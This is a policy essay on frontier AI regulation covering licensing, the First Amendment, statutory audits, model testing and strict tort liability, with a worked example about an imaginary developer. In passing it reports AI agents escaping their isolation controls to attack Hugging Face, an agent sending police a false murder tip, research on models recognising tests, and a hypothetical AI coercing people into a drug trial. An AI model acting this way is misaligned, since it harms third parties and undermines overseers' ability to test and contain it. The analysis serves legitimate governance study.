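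Anthropic's experience illustrates these dangers. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, though a court temporarily blocked the designation. So when the Commerce Department acted in June, outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to a real flaw in Fable or punishing an opponent. Officials may have had good grounds, but they did not have to publish their reasons.

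Conner and Anthropic both conclude that Congress should put the power in statute. Conner would allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision. This answers much of the objection, since a refusal that must cite a published standard is easier to contest. But a company that needs approval for its next model still has reason to agree to an improper request about the current one, and if it agrees, the request never reaches a court.

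### Free speech and the need for a statute

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether a model licence is a prior restraint depends on whether a model is speech. Courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing encryption software. A district court treated his source code as speech but, as Mark and Scher note, the case left no binding precedent.

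Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms, and the text that people use a model to write, but probably not its weights. The distinction is plausible because an algorithm can communicate an idea to another programmer, while weights mainly make a machine work. They also expect a licence to survive even if courts treat a model as speech, provided the procedure protects the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal and get a prompt ruling. An unpublished scheme with no right of challenge would probably fail that test. Mark and Scher are more doubtful about a proposal to classify AI research, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before it could stop scientists from publishing.

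The more immediate legal obstacle is the lack of a statute. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, and the June order cites no specific law. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to build a compulsory permit system on the order. The lack of a statute has not helped the companies much so far. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, which left nothing to challenge, and the controls on Anthropic rested on separate export powers, which Congress has largely shielded from ordinary court review. The MONITOR Act would supply the missing authority and would also give developers something definite to challenge.

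### The framework as a licence application

A safety framework could supply much of a licence application. It already sets out the risks, tests, thresholds and safeguards, so the developer would mainly have to add the model's results and explain why they were good enough. Signatories to the EU Code do something similar in their Model Reports. To turn the Code into a licensing system, the EU would have to require every report before release and prohibit release until the AI Office approved the model.

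An authority could also approve the framework first and then check each new model against it. American aviation regulators similarly certify an aircraft's design and separately approve its manufacture. Approving the framework would restore the step that Braithwaite thought essential and the states left out. The check on each model could then be fairly quick, which would reduce delays. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included one element of this approach, a review of whether the largest developers' safety practices were adequate.

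Most frameworks would need heavy revision before an authority could use them to approve models. Stelling and colleagues found that they rarely state in measurable terms how much risk the company would tolerate. An authority cannot refuse a model for exceeding an unstated limit. It would have to set at least some thresholds itself, because accepting whatever limit the developer chose would give public approval to the company's own standard.

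Frameworks might instead persuade legislators that licensing is unnecessary. Tillipman observes that agreeing to a voluntary regime is a company's best argument against a compulsory one, and a company can likewise cite SB 53 as proof that the state has already acted. Newsom's record is consistent with this, since he vetoed a ban on releasing dangerous models and signed a disclosure law a year later. Yet less than six months after SB 53 took effect, an administration opposed to regulation took two models off the market, and less than a year after it took effect, a Californian senator proposed licensing.

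The frameworks had little visible influence on either event. Officials relied on their own classified cyber test. When Anthropic publicly defended Fable, it cited thousands of hours of adversarial testing and the safeguards described in its launch announcement, but not the framework it had published to comply with SB 53.

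## Evaluations and audits required by law

A legislature can let developers decide whether to release a model and still require someone else to check their work. Illinois did this in July 2026, when it adopted California's framework duty and added a yearly audit by an outside firm. The EU Code requires outsiders to test models. California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. In December, six companies promised the White House that they would each hire an auditor by the end of the year. People tend to call all of this "auditing" or "evaluation", although the checks cover different things.

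### Model tests, compliance audits and adequacy reviews

Tarn, the imaginary company, promised in its first framework not to release a model that could help novices with a biological weapon unless a filter screened every answer. A model test would measure what the model can do. Testers might give people with no training in biology a harmless stand-in task, let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. They might also spend some weeks trying to get past the filter.

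A compliance audit would cover Tarn's conduct. The auditor would check server logs to see whether the filter was running on the day of release and whether it screened every answer, and would question the staff who approved the launch. In an adequacy review, the reviewer would judge whether a model with this filter is safe enough to release. Measurements alone cannot settle that, because the reviewer must first decide how much risk is acceptable.

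Tarn could pass a compliance audit even if a patient student could get around its filter in an afternoon, because it never promised that the filter would be hard to beat. It could also fail the audit with a harmless model if its staff forgot to run a test that the framework required.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require none of these outside checks. According to CSIS, legislators removed the audit requirements from both bills, and a developer now only has to disclose whether it used outside assessors.

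### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is otherwise close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue and the same ten topics for a framework. As in California, a developer has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic.

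The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, developers must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency. The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. By then, the large developers will have had frameworks under California's law for two years.

Every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that first counts as large on 1 January 2029 would become subject to this duty 90 days later, on 1 April. The audit covers the section of the Act that deals with the framework, reports on new models, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the developer's framework covers it.

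The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted technical experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require it to read sensitive material on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

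The auditor then writes a signed report that covers:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff to run them and given them enough power;
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

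Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep those redactions. A developer could therefore black out a criticism of its security and give officials only a general description of what it removed. It must, however, keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

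A large developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same maximums as in New York. The Act sets no penalty for auditors. If an auditor wrote a careless or dishonest report, the state or the client would have to rely on other law, such as fraud law. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors as well.

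A bad audit report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. Its main legal effect is indirect, because breaking the framework is itself a violation and the auditor's description of a deviation would help the attorney general build a case. Cooley (2026) says the Act moves from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. This is true of the company's procedures, but the audit need not show whether the safeguards work, since the auditor doesn't have to test a model and the recommendations the Act requires concern compliance, not safety.

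Even so, an auditor with access to internal records could have found out in 2026 whether OpenAI had privately assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project found missing from its reports.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and the company had ignored them. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. An Illinois auditor might have read those emails, but the Act would have required a report on the missing checks only if OpenAI's framework had promised them or if their absence revealed a weakness in its internal controls. Because audits are annual, the report might also have come after the break-in.

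### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

The AI Act itself does not require outside evaluation, as CSIS notes, but the Code of Practice requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The signatory must include any reports the evaluators write in the Model Report it gives the AI Office.

One of the Code's two exemptions lets a signatory skip outside testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already been through the full assessment. It will mostly apply to smaller or older designs, because a model more capable than its predecessors is unlikely to qualify.

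The other exemption covers a signatory that looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must treat the lack of outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters evidently expected evaluators to be scarce. However, a company could abuse the exemption by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office can limit this, since the signatory must justify using the exemption and the Act lets the Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

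After release, the Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. Illinois has no comparable rule, but it requires an outsider to assess whether a developer has kept to its framework, while signatories to the Code assess this themselves. A developer that operates in both places will be subject to both sets of rules.

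### Independent verification organisations

Independent verification organisations are private assessors with government credentials. The idea resembles "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In their scheme, a government sets targets for results and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition should then produce better methods than a legislature could write, provided the government withdraws the licence of any regulator that lets its clients miss the targets.

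California provides for state-designated auditors but does not require developers to use them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, as creating this voluntary tier. The criteria for designation are due by 1 May 2027, and the scheme's effect will depend largely on whether they call for model tests, compliance audits or something broader. Developers that volunteer gain a modest benefit if someone later sues them over harm from their AI, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" their liability.

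A second Californian law, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register for anyone who conducts AI audits, with standards on independence and reporting from 2029. It does not require any developer to have an audit. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but it barely regulates those auditors. The two states' laws could partly make up for each other's gaps if auditors who work for Californian companies under the Illinois Act also have to register in California. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both Californian laws and to prepare recommendations that would cover compulsory verification.

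### Federal testing agreements

The federal government tests models under agreements with their developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also announced that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI can evaluate models before release, but the agreements are memoranda of understanding, which courts normally do not enforce.

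Government testers have an advantage over private auditors because they don't depend on developers for their fees, but they may face pressure from their own superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff of the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to one of its offices. The report raised concerns about the centre's independence. Officials could overlook a bad result from a company they favoured, or use one to punish a company they disliked.

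### The White House deadline of 31 December 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls were working, and to have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

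The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet.

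The deadline has no legal force, so a company without an auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the president but not a statute. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding", and Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", which suggests that the steps are not yet law.

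The promise could still have some legal effect in other ways. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor might face a claim for deceiving the public, as OpenAI now does over its statements about secure testing. Federal agencies could favour bidders that keep to the accord. And although the White House cannot enforce the promise, if a large developer included the audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for not having the audit done, because the law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

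Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply. The purpose of the audit has also become less clear. In September the auditor was to assess a company's controls, but the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring someone "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing models. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

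| Scheme | Do outsiders test models? | Do outsiders audit compliance? | Does anyone outside judge adequacy? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No | No outside check |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes |
| EU Code | Yes, with two exemptions | No, the signatory assesses itself | The AI Office can challenge the framework | For signatories |
| California SB 813 | Depends on criteria due by May 2027 | Depends on the same criteria | Depends on the same criteria | No |
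| CAISI agreements | Yes | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Unclear | Of internal controls | No | No |

### Auditors who want to be hired again

An auditor that a company selects and pays has a reason to please it, even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed, because the company can choose another firm next year. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They left some plants under the usual system. For the others, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

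Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just inside the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Illinois is closer to the usual system. Its ban on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result removes the most obvious incentives, but the developer still chooses the firm, and the state doesn't pay for the work or repeat any of it.

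The problem gets worse if anyone can become an auditor. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, but let the evaluators certify themselves without holding a licence or meeting any standard. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

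Bullock was writing about Anthropic's draft, but his argument applies partly to Illinois, where the Act contains rules on auditors' independence and competence but no official verifies in advance that an auditor meets them. Hashim contrasts the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill that provides for standards or licensing for evaluators. California's register is a milder version of the same remedy.

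Licensing screens out incompetent auditors more reliably than lenient ones. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001, was among the most respected firms in a licensed profession, and it earned about as much from Enron for other services as for the audit. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit and by creating a board that inspects audit firms' work. A similar board for AI could pick a few audits each year and redo parts of them. In Illinois, the published audit report provides one useful check. Readers can compare auditors' methods and notice if a firm never finds a deviation, as long as the developer has not redacted too much.

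### A shortage of auditors

Few people know enough about frontier models to find what a developer has missed, and many of them work for developers. The rest often have several roles, as SaferAI did when it graded a framework that it had helped to write. The Illinois Act seems to allow for this shortage by accepting a firm's experience of "employing or contracting with" experts, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. That might work well for a compliance audit, because accountants already check records and controls, but it would be a poor basis for testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

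One remedy is to give auditors time to prepare. Illinois left almost 18 months between the signing of the Act and the first audit, which gives auditing firms a reason to train people for work they know is coming. The six companies in the White House accord gave themselves four weeks, and they may all approach the same few organisations at once. The Code's free access for independent evaluators should also help, because researchers can learn how to test frontier models without first winning a contract. Congress could instead build expertise within government. The proposed SAFE AI Act would do this by placing federal evaluators inside the companies.

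### What a model test can support

A more basic objection is that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more powerful AI, made this argument in a 2024 paper. If testers get a model to break into a secure server, they have shown that it can. If they fail, the model may be incapable, or they may have used the wrong prompts, given it too little time or lacked a tool that has yet to be invented. Developers and regulators nevertheless use such failures to justify releasing a model.

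Tests can also miss rare failures because they cover only a sample of possible attempts. Suppose that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past Tarn's filter and every one fails. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If users then make 100,000 attempts of the same kind, around 100 successes would still be consistent with the test. The calculation also doesn't cover methods that real attackers may try but the testers never thought of.

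A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat in it, but a test is weak evidence against deception if a deceptive model would recognise it and behave well.

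The objection is strongest against claims that a capable model is trustworthy, and weaker where the model is far from dangerous. If a model cannot do the easy parts of building a weapon, even with its safeguards off and a skilled team helping it, testers have good reason to think it can't do the hard parts, at least for some months. Companies can widen this margin by setting their thresholds well below the level of real danger. Besides questioning the finished product, evaluators can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, read its written reasoning, or study its internal workings. The Code's access provisions support some of this. For a model that is already dangerous, a developer can rely on safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to defeat them, such as a test environment with no internet connection. An auditor can inspect those safeguards directly.

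### The framework as the auditor's standard

An auditor needs a standard to compare conduct with, and a published framework provides one. The Illinois legislature could therefore add its audit in a single subsection, without writing any technical rules. The White House accord has no such document, so its auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply. A framework also makes model tests more useful, because it specifies in advance which result should trigger which safeguard.

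How much easier the audit becomes depends on the framework's wording. An auditor can check whether Tarn's filter screened every answer, but is no better able than a court to check a promise to "consider" further safeguards. California's July 2025 draft required auditors to identify passages too unclear to check. Illinois left out that rule, so a developer with a thoroughly vague framework may receive a clean report under its Act.

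Frameworks help least with adequacy reviews, because a reviewer cannot use a company's own promises to judge whether those promises are good enough. The reviewer needs a risk limit set by someone else, and so far neither Illinois nor the White House has set one. An Illinois auditor who thought Tarn's filter was useless would not be required to say so.

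## Strict liability for harm

A developer can pass every audit and still cause harm. Courts then decide who pays under tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury. How much the victim has to prove depends on the liability rule, and a strict rule could give developers a reason to take precautions that no safety framework mentions.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

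Under negligence, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the developer's activity caused it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples from American law. People who do either must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Courts call such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can cause great harm even when done carefully.

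Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took care, but the victim has to prove the defect. When the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was negligent.

Negligence, strict liability and product liability would treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face differently. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that agents running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. A court would ask whether those controls were reasonable in a negligence case, but under strict liability it would ask only whether OpenAI's agents did the damage. Product liability fits badly because OpenAI was testing the agents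 and had not sold them to anyone.

### Why economists expect strict liability to work

A developer keeps the profits from a risky model, but other people suffer much of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change. Governments can tax carbon because they can measure emissions, but nobody can trace a flood to a particular power station. With AI, the risk is hard to measure in advance, but people can often trace the harm to a particular system afterwards, which favours liability over a tax.

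If a developer expects to pay for all the harm its models cause, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A negligence rule can produce the same result if courts know which precautions are worthwhile, but courts usually look at a narrow set of choices. Weil points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell showed formally that negligence can lead people to take proper care in an activity while still doing too much of it, whereas strict liability corrects both the level of care and the amount of activity.

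### A $30 million precaution

Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary company with the biological-weapons filter, has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance and prevent $50 million in expected harm each year, so the public would be better off if Tarn took it.

Under strict liability, Tarn expects to pay $100 million in damages without the precaution. With it, Tarn expects to pay $50 million in damages plus the precaution's $30 million cost, a total of $80 million, so it takes the precaution.

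Under negligence, Tarn's choice depends on what victims can prove. If a court would certainly find Tarn careless for skipping the precaution, Tarn would owe damages for the half of disasters that the precaution would have prevented. Those expected damages are $50 million, so Tarn again saves money by spending the $30 million. But if the precaution is new and no competitor uses it, victims may struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have taken it. If Tarn puts their chance of success below 60%, it expects to save money by skipping the precaution, because 60% of $50 million is $30 million.

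Under a publish-and-follow duty, Tarn would not break SB 53 or RAISE by skipping a precaution it never promised. Even if it had promised the precaution, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far less than the $30 million saved by skipping it. Tarn would still have to consider negligence law, which applies alongside both statutes.

Now suppose Tarn has only $5 billion. It cannot lose more than it has, so under strict liability its expected loss is $50 million without the precaution and $25 million with it. Tarn would pay $30 million to save $25 million, so it skips the precaution, although the public would gain as much from it as before. With these figures, a company needs at least $6 billion for the precaution to be worth taking.

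| Rule | Tarn's expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Tarn's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, Tarn can pay in full | $100 million | $80 million | Takes it |
| Negligence, victims can prove carelessness | $50 million | $30 million | Takes it |
| Negligence, victims cannot prove carelessness | $0 | $30 million | Skips it |
| Publish-and-follow duty alone, no promise made | $0 | $30 million | Skips it |
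| Strict liability, Tarn has $5 billion | $50 million | $55 million | Skips it |

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a similar result with a formal model. An AI supplier chooses how far to open itself to checks and how much to spend on reducing harm. It discloses only the minimum that buyers demand, because further openness would make a penalty more likely. In one illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience, an unaudited supplier whose customers can't easily leave cuts the chance of harm only from 60% to 37%. Liability tied to the harm itself makes the supplier do more to reduce it, even if regulators detect little. But Burnat and Davidson assume that such liability can be enforced, and victims, like regulators, need evidence.

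### Gabriel Weil's case for AI

Weil, a law professor, has made the fullest argument for putting liability at the centre of AI regulation. He wants courts or legislatures to treat training and releasing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities. He argues that under current law, a developer that runs the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if someone bypasses its model's safeguards to commit a massive fraud, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

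He also thinks standard practice is the wrong test for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe. A negligence rule gives developers a reason to adopt known precautions, but strict liability also gives them a reason to invent better ones, or to hold a model back until someone does, and it lets them decide how to reduce the risk.

In a summary of his main paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that other scholars largely accept his account of existing law but find his proposals much more controversial. Support for strict liability grew after the break-in at Hugging Face. Less than a month later, Porcaro (2026) called for the same treatment in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous activities. Kahn (2026) described the growing support that October in *Strict liability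 is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. By then, Anthropic had admitted that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

### Harm that no company could pay for

The $5 billion version of Tarn has what lawyers call a judgment-proof problem, and even the largest developers would have it in a bad enough disaster. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

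He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and a hundred of them each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in all. If the jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

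American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

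The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must make the same kind of estimate when deciding how strict to be, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. The Hugging Face incident would be a natural test because ordinary damages for the data might be small even if the agents could have done far worse. The data reportedly taken were the answers to a benchmark for hacking skills, which Porcaro describes as fairly benign.

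Weil's scheme works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, courts can charge developers for harm 1,000 times larger than they could pay at once, but if there are ten, only for harm ten times larger. Weil does not expect near misses to be rare, but he accepts that if they were, governments might need to approve models before release. The worst case for his scheme is a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because courts would have no earlier accident for which to punish its developer.

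### Insurance

A legislature could also require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose Tarn were worth $5 billion and had to buy $10 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. Tarn would again save $50 million by spending $30 million on the precaution.

This depends on the insurer being able to check that Tarn has taken the precaution. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and Tarn will have even less reason to be careful because the insurer would pay for the disaster. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting clients, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover careless ones.

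Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have set premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. For frontier AI, he recommends a compulsory policy that covers only catastrophes, from a single specialised insurer that the developers ideally own together. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, since all would pay for any one company's disaster. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

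Weil wants the required insurance coverage to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could find neither an insurer nor enough capital to insure itself could not release the model. He calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation, and in practice it would make the insurer a private licensing authority.

He rejects the nuclear industry's arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American plant operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe after an accident. A cap helps an industry get insurance, and victims get a reliable source of payment up to the limit. But it also removes the operator's financial reason to prevent damage above the cap, so the law recreates the problem of the $5 billion Tarn.

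### Tracing harm and chilling innovation

Even under strict liability, a claimant must prove causation, which may be hard if a terrorist used several models and a textbook to build a weapon. The developer will say that the attacker was responsible, or that another source would have worked just as well. Some harms have no suitable claimant. Weil concedes that nobody could bring an ordinary tort case over AI interference in an election. Nor could anyone sue a company for pushing a competitor into a careless release by publishing a model's weights.

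Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act, and they worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. In a 2024 essay answering their article, Weil replies that strict liability would discourage a model only when the risks exceeded the benefits, and that this should be the aim.

This is true only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a model earns Tarn $60 million a year and brings other people $200 million in benefits that Tarn can't charge for. Under strict liability, the precaution and the remaining risk would cost Tarn $80 million, so it would withdraw a model that does far more good than harm. Under negligence, it would pay only for the $30 million precaution and would keep the model available. Weil would have the government subsidise useful models instead of excusing developers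 from the harm they cause. That would work in principle, but a legislature could easily pass the liability rule without the subsidy.

Kahn lists two more side effects. Strict liability could discourage developers from publishing their models' weights, since they cannot control what users do with them. It might also push AI companies into their customers' markets, presumably because a developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes might prefer to run the business itself.

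### Frameworks as evidence in court

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE lets victims sue a developer for breaking its framework, though SB 53 lets employees sue and recover legal fees if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. Gluck writes that RAISE prohibits private lawsuits, but the New York State Senate's amending bill provides only that the act does not create a right to bring them.

Both laws leave other remedies in place, so victims can still sue for negligence and use the framework as evidence. Legislators in both states wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", the language of negligence law.

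A developer that followed its framework would cite this as proof of care, but a court might not find it sufficient. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs' owner had not fitted them with working radios, which would have received storm warnings. Few tug owners had done so, but the court still held the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

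Victims could also use the frameworks of a developer's competitors. If three competitors promise a precaution that Tarn left out, Tarn will find it harder to argue that a reasonable company would have left it out too. Publication could therefore raise the victims' chance of success above the 60% at which Tarn would take the precaution. This makes negligence law work better, but only for precautions that some developer has already promised.

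Victims would have a stronger case if the developer had violated its own framework. Californian courts presume that someone who violated a statute was negligent if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent and the victim was the kind of person it was meant to protect. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, victims could argue that a breach triggers this presumption. The developer might reply that the law is about transparency and does not set a standard of care. No court has decided whether the presumption applies. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* also expects consumers to use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices.

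A framework can also show that a developer knew about a danger. If Tarn described a risk in detail and then released the model without the safeguard it had said was necessary, victims would have a much better case for recklessness, and so for punitive damages. Like the fines, this gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Following a framework would protect a developer from liability only if a statute provided for it. Gluck notes that neither state's law offers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that comply. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over the use of a model by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish certain documents about the model. In 2024 Anthropic suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices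 in a way that contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practices may not be good enough. If a statute protected any developer that followed its own framework, Tarn could leave out the $30 million precaution and face no claim.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept liability based on fault rather than making it strict, but it would have made victims' claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

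Some members of the European Parliament want to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for a new law and the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. By then, OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

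The EU has extended strict product liability to software, including AI. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), member states must put the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Some guides say after 9 December because they follow the original text, which the EU has since corrected. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, which matters for AI models because developers revise them often.

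A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it does not cover purely financial losses. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and because OpenAI had not put the agents that attacked the company on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well.

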